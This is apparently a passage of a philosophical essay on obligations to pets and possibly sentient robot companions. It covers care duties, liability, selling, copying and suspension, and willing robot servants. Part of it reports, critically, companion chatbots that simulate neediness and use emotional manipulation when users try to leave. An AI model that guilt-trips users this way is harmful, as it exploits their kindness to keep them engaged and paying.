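If a robot pet can suffer and is miserable when nobody plays with it, then on Burgess-Jackson's account its buyer has to play with it, at least if it could otherwise have gone to someone who would. On Palmer's account, the duty falls first on the manufacturer, because it made the robot crave attention and then sold it. It is hard to name anyone who made dogs dependent in this way. On the relationship account, the duty falls on whoever the robot has become attached to, who might be the buyer's elderly father if he is at home with it all day.

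The buyer may need the company's help to meet her obligation. Norlock borrows from Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher of care, the idea that people who look after a dependent come to depend on others for the means to do it. Cat owners rely on vets and on affordable cat food. The families who owned Moxie, the talking robot whose maker closed, relied on that one firm's servers. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) cites Robert Goodin, who thinks dependence is especially dangerous when a much weaker party needs something vital, can get it from only one source, and depends on that source's discretion. A dog is usually in that position with its owner, and a Moxie that could suffer would have been in it with the manufacturer.

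But all three accounts assume that the companion has interests that can go unmet. A sourdough starter, the live mixture of flour, water and yeast that bakers use to raise bread, satisfies almost every other condition. The baker took it on, she made it herself, it dies if she doesn't feed it, and she may have named it and become fond of it. She still doesn't wrong it by letting it dry out, because it feels nothing. It needs feeding only in the sense that a car needs oil, to keep working, and Sony's robot dog Aibo needs charging in the same sense. If a robot feels nothing, its owner cannot owe it anything, however sincerely she took it on.

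### Duties to other people about the robot

The owner of an unfeeling robot may still owe it to somebody else to look after the robot. Suppose a girl goes away to camp and her father promises to keep her Tamagotchi alive, an electronic pet that Domus (2026) describes as dying for lack of attention. If he forgets, he has let his daughter down. He owes this care to her, because she can release him from it. If she rings from camp to say she is bored with the toy, he can stop, though he would still have to feed her hamster if she said the same about that.

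Manufacturers can have duties of this kind too. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers acknowledge a duty of care to users who might invest money or emotion in their AI companions. It mentions a 2023 update to the chatbot Replika that reportedly left many users devastated, which is a harm to them even if the update did not harm the chatbot.

The robot ethicist Kate Darling also thinks that cruelty to robots could encourage cruelty in general, which would give every owner an indirect duty not to be cruel to her robot. *Are robots like animals?* discusses a reply by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who doubt that even violence to animals is strongly linked to violence to people, since many farmers and abattoir workers do violent things to animals at work without becoming violent to people. They add that if cruelty to robots did have this effect,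 we could stop making robots that show signs of suffering, which is not a way we could protect dogs.

### Needs that the seller put there

Many companies have given their products more apparent needs. The Tamagotchi was an early success, and some companion chatbots now ask for comfort in words. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said her companion kept asking whether she actually loved him or was only there because he met some need of hers. Participants said such pleas worked and that they felt obligated to care for their companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, reports that users sometimes felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence, even though they knew it was artificial.

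These apparent needs can make it hard to leave a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to be abandoning someone who needs her. It cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all five used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave.

If a companion only appears to need reassurance, its user has no duty to reassure it and can close the app without wronging it. Any guilt she feels about leaving shows how well the design works. The company, however, may well be wronging her if it uses her kindness to keep her paying. *A Responsive Present* recommends that companions avoid jealousy, neediness and simulated distress, so that users don't feel responsible for feelings the companion claims to have.

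Some artificial needs are benign. A parent might reasonably give a child a Tamagotchi for practice before buying a hamster, though it may not be very good practice. Tombot, a company that makes robot pets, concedes on its page *What Defines a Pet* that owners are unlikely to put a virtual pet's desires before their own. It also reports the psychologist Peter Kahn's view that children learn from live animals that their own desires don't always come first.

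If a robot's need were real, it would matter just as much to the robot even if a seller had created that need to make money. Healey and Pepper imagine that Anna pushes a child into a pond because she craves the power of directing the rescue. The bystanders still have to follow her orders if that is the only way to save the child. But Anna can't use the child's need for rescue to justify her power over them, because she created that need. A manufacturer that built robots to feel lonely would be much like Anna. Buyers would have to keep their robots company, but the manufacturer couldn't defend the product by saying that lonely robots need homes.

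Healey and Pepper apply this argument to pet keeping. They say that by breeding animals to be playful and docile, people have created animals that often can't meet their own needs, so we can't use those needs to justify keeping pets. They agree that we often have a duty to look after the pets that already exist.

Breeding a spaniel that hates being alone may be worse than programming a robot to complain when its owner goes out, because the spaniel is unhappy in an empty house whether or not anyone hears it, while the robot may feel nothing. The motives can still be similar, since people bred dogs to want our company partly because we enjoy theirs.

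A software company can also control a need far more precisely than a breeder can. It can time a companion's distress for the moment the user tries to leave, and it can remove the distress from every copy with an update. If the distress were real, the company would be more blameworthy than the breeder, because it could so easily have left the distress out. The owner of a lonely robot could also ask the manufacturer to remove the loneliness, which the spaniel's owner cannot do. If being lonely did the robot no good, removing the loneliness might be kinder than playing with the robot every evening.

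### Who pays when a companion does damage

Owners also have to answer for what their companions do to other people. Suppose a dog bolts through a market and knocks an old man over. If its owner is strictly liable, she has to pay even if she did nothing wrong, whereas if she is liable only for negligence, she has to pay only if she was careless, for example by leaving the gate open. Under the traditional common-law rule, she is strictly liable for an ordinary pet only if she knew that particular animal had a dangerous habit, such as biting strangers. England has a version of this rule in the Animals Act 1971, while California makes a dog's owner liable even for its first bite. Owners can also face criminal charges. Healey and Pepper note that the UK's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to let any dog be dangerously out of control, even at home.

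In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues proposed making owners liable for "the negligent supervision" of a semi-autonomous robot, as they already are for a domesticated animal, because robots and animals can both behave unpredictably (quoted in *Are robots like animals?*). For example, someone who let a heavy robot wander about a crowded party might have to pay if it broke a guest's toe.

Johnson and Verdicchio agree that somebody should pay, but they think the comparison with animals is misleading. A dog's owner can train the dog but did not create it, whereas people create the whole robot. They understand its circuits completely, write its instructions and set up whatever learning it does. So although a robot may be unpredictable, its behavior can be traced to its makers in a way that a dog's cannot be traced to its owner. Johnson and Verdicchio would therefore treat a robot as a manufactured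 product.

Danaher replies that robots are less transparent than this suggests. Large teams build them from existing parts, and some of their software is opaque even to experts. He also doubts that understanding how something works makes us responsible for what it does. Scientists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they aren't responsible for its behaviour.

Danaher is right about the software, and large AI models have made his point stronger. The worm is a weaker example, because the scientists didn't make it or sell it to anyone. Johnson and Verdicchio could also rely less on what manufacturers know and more on their ability to fix robots they have already sold. A breeder who learns that her puppies grow up to bite can't retrain all the ones she has sold, but the maker of a robot that keeps tripping people can often send every robot a correction overnight.

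The European Union's new rules also treat robots as products. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Suppose a robot dog trips a visitor on the stairs because of a defect. The manufacturer has to compensate her for her injuries even if it wasn't careless. If the software was still under its control, it can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A court deciding whether the robot was defective has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the visitor can claim against the importer instead.

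The directive does not make ordinary owners liable. If the robot had no defect but its owner had left it on a dark staircase, the visitor would have to claim against the owner under national law, usually by proving negligence. If a defect and the owner's carelessness both contributed to the fall, the visitor can still recover the full amount from the manufacturer. Someone who substantially modifies a robot without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's liability. These rules are close to what Johnson and Verdicchio wanted, but they leave countries free to make owners answer for negligent supervision, as Schaerer and colleagues proposed.

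### Is responsibility a sign of moral status?

If the law held people liable for their robots as it does for their dogs, that wouldn't show that robots have the same moral status as dogs. In Germany, the keeper of a family dog is strictly liable if it hurts someone, but the keeper of a car is also strictly liable for most injuries it causes on the road. A shepherd whose working dog hurts someone can escape liability by showing that he supervised it properly. The sheepdog can suffer as much as the family dog and the car can't suffer at all, so the rules must depend on something other than moral status, perhaps on whether the keeper needs the animal for a living.

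An owner's duty to look after a robot doesn't show that the robot has interests, because the duty may exist for other people's sake. The owner of a car has to maintain its brakes for the sake of other people on the road, whereas the owner of a dog has to feed it for the dog's sake. If we knew only that a robot's owner had to service it every year, we couldn't tell which kind of duty this was without first finding out whether the robot had interests.

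Moral status affects what an owner may do to prevent harm. Danaher describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it by remote control as it charged at him. Dog owners could in principle carry a similar device, and it might prevent many bites, but the law doesn't require them to, probably because most of us would find it cruel. Hardly anyone thinks it is cruel to fit a robot with an emergency stop. If people began to object for the robot's sake, we could infer that they believed it had moral status, although they might be mistaken.

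## Does taking a companion on limit the right to sell it?

A dog may live for twelve years or more, and its owner may not want it for all of them. The law nearly always lets her sell it, but many people feel that taking on a companion commits the owner to more than looking after it until she finds a buyer.

### Cato's slaves and Kant's dog

The feeling is at least as old as the Greek biographer Plutarch. In *Life of Cato the Elder*, he describes how Cato, a Roman statesman famous for his thrift, worked his slaves as hard as he could and sold them when they grew old. Plutarch calls this the mark of a very mean nature. He says we shouldn't treat living creatures like shoes or pots and pans, which we throw away when they wear out. He would not sell even an ox that had worked for him just because it was old, much less an elderly man. He prefers the example of the Athenians, who turned their hardest-working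 mules loose to graze while they were building the Parthenon. One mule came back on its own and trotted alongside the teams hauling wagons up to the Acropolis, and the citizens voted to feed it at public expense for the rest of its life.

Plutarch thinks that law and justice apply only to human beings, so he does not say that the ox has a claim in justice. But he thinks kindness extends to animals, and that being gentle with them is good practice for being kind to people. He also considers what a sale is like for the one sold. It would take the old man from his usual place and way of life, as if from his native land. Plutarch adds that the man would be as useless to the buyer as to the seller. That ought to make a seller wonder what the buyer has in mind, since someone who pays for an ox that can't plough probably wants to eat it.

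Some seventeen centuries later, Immanuel Kant gave his students similar advice, in a lecture quoted in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018). He said that a master must reward a dog that has served him long and faithfully, and must look after it until it dies when it can no longer serve. In Kant's view, a man who has the dog shot because it is no longer useful does not wrong the dog, but he damages his own kindly and humane qualities, which he ought to show to people.

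Both limits are narrower than they first appear. They protect animals that have grown old after years of work, but have little bearing on the sale of a healthy two-year-old dog. They also depend heavily on gratitude, yet most of us would think it wrong to abandon a dog by the roadside even if it had spent four years biting visitors and damaging furniture and had earned very little gratitude.

An owner might have four other reasons not to sell, each of which limits her in a different way: a promise she made, the animal's dependence on her, the harm it would suffer from losing her, and what the sale would show about her.

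### A promise to give the animal back

Many shelters and breeders make new owners promise to return an animal rather than pass it on. In 2007, the American comedian Ellen DeGeneres adopted a small dog called Iggy from a Californian rescue group, Mutts and Moms. Iggy did not get on with her cats, so she gave him to her hairdresser's family. Her contract required her to return him to the group if she couldn't keep him. The group took him from the family's home, and DeGeneres wept about it on her talk show.

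The contract barred DeGeneres from giving the dog away or selling it, but it did not oblige her to keep a dog that fought with her cats. A return clause like this restricts who gets the animal next but leaves the owner free to part with it. She owes it to the group to keep her word, and the group can release her from the promise if it approves of the home she has found.

She may not ignore the clause even if the new home is obviously a good one. A rescue group asks for the promise because it wants to check homes itself, and nearly everyone who gives a dog to a friend believes that the friend is suitable. But if the group has closed or would have to put the dog down, returning the dog would defeat the purpose of the promise, and a private home would serve that purpose better.

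A promise can limit the right to sell a companion whether or not the companion has feelings, because people can make promises about anything. Someone who promised to return a borrowed robot to her brother may not sell it to a stranger. But an owner who bought her dog and signed nothing has made no such promise, so any limit on her right to sell it has to come from something else.

### The animal's dependence

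A dog's owner has to see that its needs are met, whether because she took it on, because people made it dependent or because of her relationship with it. She doesn't have to meet them all herself. Parents have to see that their children learn to read, but they can leave most of the teaching to a school. Similarly, she can sell the dog to someone who will feed it, walk it and take it to the vet, because its needs will still be met.

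The animal's dependence therefore limits her choice of buyer. She should not sell a collie to a man who is out for fourteen hours a day, or to someone she has found out nothing about. It also limits when she can sell. She should not sell a puppy before it is weaned, or a dog the week before an operation that its buyer can't afford. She also has to be honest, because hiding the fact that a dog bites cheats the buyer and puts the dog at risk. A buyer who discovers it later may get rid of the dog in a hurry.

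If she makes sensible enquiries and the buyer neglects the dog anyway, most of the blame is his. She might still have a duty to take the dog back if she can, particularly if nobody else will.

### Losing a familiar keeper

A dog could go to a home that meets all its ordinary needs and still miss its owner. How much it would suffer is partly an empirical question. In 2001, the Hungarian ethologist Márta Gácsi and her colleagues reported that adult dogs at rescue centres began to treat a stranger as an attachment figure after a few short sessions together. Guide dogs also give some reason to think that dogs can adapt to a new owner. A volunteer typically raises the puppy for about a year, a trainer takes over, and the dog then goes to a blind person, with whom it may work for years.

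This suggests that a change of keeper need not do lasting harm, but it doesn't show that the change is painless. The rescue dogs had little human company and may have bonded with a new person faster than a dog coming from a family home would. A dog can also form a new bond while still missing the old one. Guide-dog organisations choose dogs with steady temperaments and plan every move.

For most dogs, then, the risk of distress is a reason to handle the move carefully. The buyer could visit a few times first, and the seller could send the dog's bed with it and explain its routine. The limit is stricter for a few animals. An old, nearly blind dog that has learned its way around one house might be so frightened elsewhere that only a pressing reason could justify selling it. A goldfish, on the other hand, is unlikely to notice a change of owner.

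### What the sale shows about the seller

Kant's reason for keeping the old dog concerns the master's character. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* defends this reason by pointing out that we deal with dogs using the same habits and skills we use with people. It adds that treating a dog's loyalty as worthless casts doubt on how much we value loyalty in one another.

Taking a companion on limits the owner's reasons for selling it more than it limits the sale itself. Suppose two women sell similar dogs to equally good homes. One is about to spend six months in hospital, and the other wants a puppy that will look better in photographs. The dogs may do equally well, but only the second woman is open to the complaint one of the children made about selling Robovie, that it was like getting a dog for a day.

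Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Cato boasted that he had left his campaign horse in Spain to spare Rome the cost of shipping it home. Plutarch leaves open whether this showed greatness of spirit or small-mindedness. Even when the motive is plainly bad, as when a woman would exchange her dog for a prettier one, the sale may be good for the animal, which loses little by leaving such an owner.

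### When keeping a companion would be worse

Sometimes owners can honour their commitment to an animal only by giving it up. A man whose memory is failing may forget to feed his spaniel for days at a time. If he loves the dog and his daughter can take it, he should let her. Keeping it out of loyalty would put his feelings ahead of the dog's need to be fed.

This is a good objection to the idea that owners must never part with their companions. The most reasonable reading of "a dog is for life" is that the owner must make sure somebody looks after the dog for its whole life. Owners usually, but not always, do this by keeping the dog themselves.

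The objection is easy to abuse, since almost anyone can persuade herself that her dog would be happier on a farm. One test is whether an owner could look after the dog properly with reasonable effort, for instance by hiring a dog walker or finding a trainer. Another is whether she foresaw the difficulty. Someone who buys a collie knowing that she will move abroad in a year should still find it a good home when she goes, but she created the problem and can't use the move as an excuse.

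The remaining limit is on giving up a companion carelessly or opportunistically. A careless owner makes no serious attempt to find out what will happen to the animal. An opportunistic owner gives up an animal that needs her or is attached to her for a small advantage, such as a little money or a newer replacement. A woman who spends a month finding the right home for a dog she can't keep is neither careless nor opportunistic, even if she sells it.

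How wrong it is to sell an animal opportunistically must depend on what the animal loses. Suppose a cat already spends most of its time next door, and the neighbour offers its owner £500 for it. The owner has made no promise to anyone, and the cat will eat just as well and hardly notice the change. If she sells it to pay for a holiday, we may think she is a little cold, but it is hard to say how she has wronged the cat.

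### Does taking money make a difference?

Giving a pet away is no better for the animal than selling it to the same person, though some people would feel easier about it. If selling the pet is wrong because the new home is bad, because the animal will pine, or because the owner shouldn't hand it over at all, then giving it to the same person is just as wrong. Similarly, nobody thinks Cato would have behaved well if he had given his old slaves away as presents instead of selling them.

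Money can still affect how the owner chooses. If two people want the dog and the less suitable one offers £200 more, she has an incentive to pick the worse home. A price can help too, because someone who has to pay is less likely to take a dog on a whim. Rescue groups commonly charge adoption fees, which also help pay for the next animal.

The price affects what a sale shows about the owner. Plutarch stresses that the old slave would fetch only a paltry sum, as if it were worse to uproot someone for so little. A family that sells its dog to pay for a child's operation has a far better excuse than one that gives its dog away out of boredom, although only the first family takes any money. We should ask whether the owner would have chosen the same home if nobody had offered to pay.

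### Sony's foster parents

An owner who no longer wants a companion robot can sell it second-hand, like a camera, but an Aibo's owner can also donate it to Sony. The company supplies donated robots to hospitals and nursing facilities through what it calls a "foster parent" program, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sony starts ‘foster parent’ program for Aibo*.

The donor receives no money, only a letter of appreciation and a small gift, according to 80 Level's *Sony Japan Opens a Foster Parents Program for Its Aibo Robot Dogs*. The foster parents pay Sony a fee. Sony particularly encourages donations from people who have cancelled the robot's cloud subscription, presumably because many of those robots sit unused.

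The scheme differs from fostering a dog in two ways. Sony wipes each robot's data, so the robot that reaches the hospital has no record of its time with the donor. And if a robot is in poor condition, Sony may use it for parts to maintain others, which 80 Level likens to organ donation. We would be horrified if a dog shelter did this to dogs in poor health. If an Aibo feels nothing, using it for parts is not wrong, and the scheme is a sensible way to get an expensive machine to people who may enjoy it. Calling the hospital a foster parent might comfort the donor, but it should not lead her to think that the companion she knew now lives there.

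### One robot dog, sold four ways

Suppose Helen bought a robot dog called Pip four years ago. It has greeted her at the door nearly every evening, but she has lost interest in it, and a stranger has offered her a few hundred pounds for it. The table covers four versions of the sale and shows which grounds would still limit her right to sell Pip. In the first three versions, Pip feels nothing.

| Version | A promise | Pip's dependence | Harm from losing its keeper | What the sale shows about Helen |
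|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset before the sale | Yes, if she made one | No | No | Very little |
| Sold with its memories | Yes, if she made one | No | No | Something, if she is careless with other people's data |
| Sold while a child is attached to it | Yes, if she made one, perhaps to the child | No | Not to Pip, but the child may be hurt | A good deal, if she ignores the child |
| Probably sentient and attached to her | Yes, if she made one, perhaps even to Pip | Yes | Yes | A good deal |

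If Helen resets Pip first, selling it is much like selling a used phone. Kant wanted masters to reward an animal's long and faithful service, but he says that we have such duties when the animal's acts spring from the same principle as human actions. Pip's four years of greetings are a poor example of that, because its makers programmed it to greet people. The character ground can still apply. If Helen sincerely believed that Pip loved her and sold it anyway to buy a better television, we could think less of her, although Pip would be no worse off. Helen also owes the buyer an honest account of Pip's battery and of any subscription the robot needs.

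In the second version, the buyer gets a robot that may still recognise Helen and know her home. It may also hold personal data, and Sony accepts no liability if an Aibo's new owner misuses what was left on it. Helen may be willing to take that risk for herself, but some of the data could concern a flatmate or the children next door, and she can't accept the risk for them. Pip itself has no more claim on her than before, because storing memories of Helen doesn't make it miss her, any more than a diary misses its writer. If Pip wandered round the buyer's flat looking for her, it might be a nuisance to him, but it wouldn't be grieving.

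The third version adds Helen's six-year-old son, Leo, who sleeps with Pip beside his bed. A sale could now do real harm, though to Leo rather than Pip. At the least, Helen should tell him beforehand and let him say goodbye, and she shouldn't sell Pip in the week he starts school. If he would be miserable for months, a few hundred pounds is a poor reason to go ahead. And if she gave Pip to him for his birthday, it may not be hers to sell. Keeping Pip but resetting it might upset Leo just as much, because it would no longer recognise him. But he might be content if Helen sold the old body and moved Pip's data into a new one, which she couldn't do with a living pet.

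In the last version, we suppose that Helen has much better evidence than a whimper that Pip can suffer and would miss her. All the limits on selling a dog would then apply to Pip. She would have to find a suitable buyer, introduce Pip to them gradually, and have a better reason for selling than boredom. She should also check that the manufacturer plans to keep its servers running. She can't be certain that Pip is sentient, but these precautions would be a small burden compared with the misery they might prevent.

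Though the reset was harmless in the first version, here it is the hardest part of the sale. Helen ought to wipe Pip's memories to protect her household's privacy, and a reset would also spare Pip from missing her. But it would destroy everything Pip had learned and every attachment it had formed, and it is doubtful whether the robot that woke up in the buyer's house would still be Pip. If it were not, Helen would be ending Pip's existence and selling its body. She might be able to delete the photographs and addresses and leave the rest alone. If the manufacturer offered only a full reset, she would have a strong reason not to sell Pip.

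### Copies, checkpoints and suspension

Ted Chiang's science-fiction novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) explores other choices that no pet owner has faced. In it, a company called Blue Gamma sells pets called digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn to talk. The digients have feelings, and Chiang thinks carefully about what owners could do to such companions, though fiction can't show whether real software will ever feel anything.

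An owner can suspend a digient, which means stopping the program and saving it as it is. When Blue Gamma goes out of business, its trainer Ana, a former zookeeper, realises that the company can suspend its dozen mascots instead of finding homes for them, as her zoo had to do for its apes. A suspended digient is never hungry, lonely or frightened, so it has no unmet needs. If dependence were the only ground for limiting what an owner may do, she could suspend her companion for ever without doing anything wrong.

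Chiang gives a reason to doubt this. A digient called Tibo comes back after a month's suspension and insists that the last outing was yesterday. When his friends eventually convince him that it wasn't, he is sad. Ana's own digient, Jax, explains that Tibo minds having missed a month more than having missed a trip to the zoo. He has lost time that he could have enjoyed, and his friends have gone on without him.

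Suspension also makes careless disposal easy. An owner who would be ashamed to leave a dog by the roadside can suspend a digient and tell herself she is only taking a break. Ana says she has never heard of anyone restarting a digient that had been suspended for more than six months. An owner who really means to come back could set a date, or ask a friend to restart the digient if she doesn't.

Jax also asks Ana to confirm that she won't suspend him, which no dog could do. She confirms it, and is relieved that he doesn't know how to extract a promise. Later, when criminals start stealing copies of digients, she suspends him without warning to keep him safe, then apologises because she had said she wouldn't. People can make promises about a dog only to other people, who can release them from those promises. A companion that understood what a promise was could hold its owner to one, and only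 the companion could release her from it.

Owners in the story can also restore a digient from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. Blue Gamma recommends that customers who find their digients too demanding return them to an easier age this way instead of looking for a new home for them. Some volunteer shelters restore unwanted digients every few days so that they don't develop problems from being abandoned. This reduces the harm of losing an owner, because the digients never remember more than a few days of it, but it also prevents them from making friends at the shelter or getting used to the place. A shelter that could do the same to dogs would reduce their distress mainly by preventing them from having continuing lives.

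If a companion can be copied, its owner can sell it and keep it too. In Chiang's story, the digients' virtual world becomes obsolete, and their owners can't afford to have them adapted to the new one. A company that makes sex dolls offers to pay for the work in return for non-exclusive rights to the digients. It would train copies of them as sexual partners and induce the copies to fall in love with its customers, while the owners kept the originals. An owner might think she was giving up almost nothing. Copying also seems to solve the problem of who gets the pet in a divorce, since either spouse can usually take a copy, although Chiang remarks that some people use a copy to get back at their former partners.

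The difficulty is that the copy remembers its owner just as well as the original does. Talbot trains a digient named Andro as his personal assistant and gives a software firm copies to try out. The original Andro still has Talbot, but the copies have lost the only owner they remember, and none of them will work for anyone else. The firm installs a filter that makes each new owner look and sound like Talbot, but it never fools the copies for more than a couple of hours, and the executives have to shut them down while they are still searching for him.

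If Talbot owes the original Andro anything because he raised it and it is attached to him, he seems to owe the copy the same, since the two have the same history until the moment of copying. He might reply that he owes something only to the Andro he kept, because the copy is a new individual that has never really met him. That would hardly help him, because he would then have created a creature that longs for someone who isn't there. The firm avoids this problem more effectively by retraining Andro from earlier checkpoints until it has a version that will accept any owner, and then sells hundreds of thousands of copies. If that version is content with whoever buys it, nobody can object that it pines, but the firm has met the objection by choosing what its product will care about.

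Copying also weakens the safeguards that protect a dog. Someone selling a dog has some reason to hesitate, because she will have to live without it, but someone selling a copy loses nothing and can sell another. A return clause helps little, because the buyer can return one copy and keep a second. In the novella, someone steals a copy of a digient called Nyyti and films himself torturing it while Nyyti's owner still has the original. Nobody can trace the copies that people run in private. If Jax could suffer, Ana might be able to justify giving him up to one stranger who would look after him. It would be much harder to justify selling even that stranger a copy if he could make a thousand more and pass them on to people she had never met.

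## Does good treatment answer the objection to ownership?

An owner who never sells her companion, and looks after it well for as long as it lasts, still owns it. Some people think that this alone is wrong if the companion has moral status. The usual reply is that a well-treated companion has nothing to complain about, which we can set out as an argument:

1. Owning a being is wrong only if it harms that being.
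2. Owning a well-kept companion does not harm it.
3. So it is not wrong to own a well-kept companion.

The example of a family dog seems to show that good treatment answers the objection to ownership. A Labrador might have two good walks a day, see a vet when it is ill and sleep on the sofa. If a visitor objected that the family owned it, the family could fairly ask what the dog was missing.

The case of a contented slave seems to refute the argument that good treatment makes ownership acceptable. A master might house a slave comfortably, give him work he enjoys and never threaten him, and the slave might sincerely say he is happy. Hardly anyone would conclude that it is acceptable for his master to own him. Yet the argument applies to him just as it does to a well-treated Labrador, so anyone who accepts it for the dog has to explain why it fails for the man.

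Perhaps ownership does harm the man. He can't move to another town, change his trade or marry without permission, and these losses are bad for him even if he has stopped minding them. A dog can't make such choices anyway, so being owned doesn't take them away. This is roughly Cochrane's reason for thinking that we may own dogs but not people. It gives us no reason to reject either premise in the case of dogs.

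Alternatively, the first premise may be false, because people can wrong one another without doing harm. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, describes a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should have chosen something healthier. She may be no worse off, but he had no business choosing for her. Bales uses the case to argue against the principle that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. Without that principle, it is hard to see why ownership in particular should be wrong only when it does harm.

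### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains what could be wrong with owning the contented man even if the man loses nothing by it. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices whenever he likes without having to answer for it. The kind master doesn't interfere, but he could start tomorrow, so the man's pleasant life depends entirely on his master's goodwill.

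A master's power over a slave has effects even when he doesn't use it. A slave who understands his position learns to watch his master's moods, laugh at his jokes and keep his own opinions to himself. Good treatment can also end for reasons that have nothing to do with the master's character. If the master dies in debt, his creditors can sell the slave to someone crueller.

A slave is at his master's mercy in a way that we are not at the mercy of a strong neighbour. The neighbour could knock us down, but he would have to answer to the police, whereas the law supports the master. Some of Pettit's critics say that what matters is the likelihood of interference, which would make the slave of a thoroughly reliable master almost free. That seems wrong, because the slave would still need permission to leave, even if his master always gave it.

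If Pettit is right, extra kindness cannot meet the objection, because the objection applies even when the master is kind. Similarly, a tenant at the mercy of a pleasant landlord needs the security of a lease, which gifts from him do not provide.

### Pets and their keepers

A dog's owner has a good deal of unchecked power over it, including the power to have it put down when it is healthy. A cat can influence its owner, for example by yowling at the bedroom door to get an early breakfast, but it has nothing comparable to the owner's power to have it neutered.

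Whether the owner's power wrongs the animal depends on what interests animals have. Cochrane argues that most animals have an interest in faring well but none in being free of a master. A dog that has never gone hungry doesn't worry that its owner might stop feeding it. If this view is right, the owner's power matters only because she might use it badly, and a reliable owner does little wrong by having it.

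Others think being an agent matters too. Pepper and Healey, in *The unjust power dynamics of pet ownership*, point out that pets have their own preferences and pursue their own goals. Gerbils dig burrows, cats hunt and dogs look for their favourite treats. They say that even an owner who loves her pet controls almost everything important about its life, and that people keep pets mainly for their own benefit. They think we should abolish pet keeping unless somebody can justify this power by appealing primarily to the pets' interests.

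Pepper and Healey also cast doubt on the second premise. A loving owner may keep one rabbit in a hutch without realising that it needs the company of other rabbits, and it will be badly off despite her kindness. Many companion animals may be less well kept than their owners believe.

Pepper and Healey's argument from agency is harder to assess, because overriding an animal's preference is sometimes plainly right. Taking chocolate away from a dog for its own sake doesn't wrong it. By contrast, DeGrazia (2022) says in *Robots with Moral Status?* that canaries matter too much for us to override an interest as important as flying merely because we like to have pretty birds in cages. Many of the preferences Pepper and Healey mention are also easy to satisfy. A gerbil, for example, can dig in a tank of deep bedding. The argument from agency therefore counts heavily against keeping canaries in small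 cages, but much less against keeping dogs whose owners let them choose the route of the walk.

In *Keeping Pets* (2011), the philosopher Hilary Bok defends keeping animals such as dogs and cats, which can live well with people if their owners understand and meet their needs. This is a convincing defence of keeping the pets that already exist, since a Labrador turned loose would probably be hit by a car or end up in a shelter. But it does not justify giving owners as much power as they now have. Toddlers can't manage alone either, yet their parents may not give them away to whoever answers an advertisement, as pet owners may.

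Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose changing people's relationship with domesticated animals without ending it. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that these animals should count as citizens of the communities they live in, because people brought them there and left them with nowhere else to go. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities can't vote but can still make their preferences known to those who know them well. Donaldson and Kymlicka think animals could take part in a similar way, with people representing their interests when the community decides on matters such as public spaces and medical care.

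A dog with this status would still live with somebody who chose its food, but its keeper would have to answer to others for how she used her power. A sceptic might object that an animal kept on a lead is hardly a citizen, and "citizen" may be too strong a word. But the proposal fits Pettit's diagnosis better than kindness or abolition does, because it puts a check on the keeper's power and doesn't require dogs to live without keepers.

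Pepper and Healey could still ask why we should breed more dogs, especially as they hold that people can't justify their power over pets by citing needs that people created. An unborn puppy has no interest in coming into existence, so the justification they ask for may be impossible to give, but parents can't give one for having children either. Most people have children because they want them, and we judge them by whether they then treat the child as mattering for its own sake. If keepers were properly accountable and the dogs were healthy, it is not clear why breeding dogs should have to meet a higher standard.

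### Companions that like to serve

The companion discussed so far has wishes that its owner might override, but a manufacturer might build one that wants to do exactly what its owner wants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building robots that have minds comparable to ours and enjoy doing jobs we dislike. He imagines one that finds clean laundry as rewarding as people find sex, and comes to your house hoping to do some washing.

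Petersen begins by arguing that nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing a stick for it, because people have bred retrievers to fetch and they obviously enjoy it. He sees no reason why throwing the stick should become wrong if we could make the dog far more intelligent without changing its desire to fetch. He thinks a life of fetching would bore us only because we don't share that desire.

Petersen accepts that slavery is wrong but says that slaves work against their will, whereas a robot that wants to do laundry does not. He also considers the objection that a life of laundry is poor compared with a life of friendship and philosophy. That would be a good objection if someone had turned a philosopher into a launderer, but the robot never had another life to lose, because it would not have existed without its desire to do laundry. Petersen adds that creating a contented creature with simple pleasures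 does not obviously make the world worse, since otherwise we would have to regret the birth of every dolphin.

Petersen, one of the most influential defenders of willing service, does not defend owning a robot companion with a mind like ours. He is strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of. If a laundry robot stops enjoying the work, it may leave, and forcing it to stay would be slavery. He suggests that a family could pay to have a robot created, much as parents pay an obstetrician, without owning it.

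The philosopher Mark Walker, who imagined a line of robot nannies, objects that creating such servants would be slavery even if they were willing. Bales does not think this is the central problem, because a willing servant would serve even if nobody owned or forced it. That is true of the servants Bales imagines, but someone who buys a companion in a shop owns it, so Walker's objection applies directly to the buyer.

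In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) test Petersen's view with more extreme cases. In one, from a comic novel by Douglas Adams, a talking cow introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is offended when one of them orders a salad. Another involves Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler that would burn off its own legs to make its owner smile. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the makers of such beings would wrong them by leaving them unable to see that they matter as much as the people they serve. The makers would also have given these beings no real chance to discover other values, which makes it doubtful that the cow can consent to anything.

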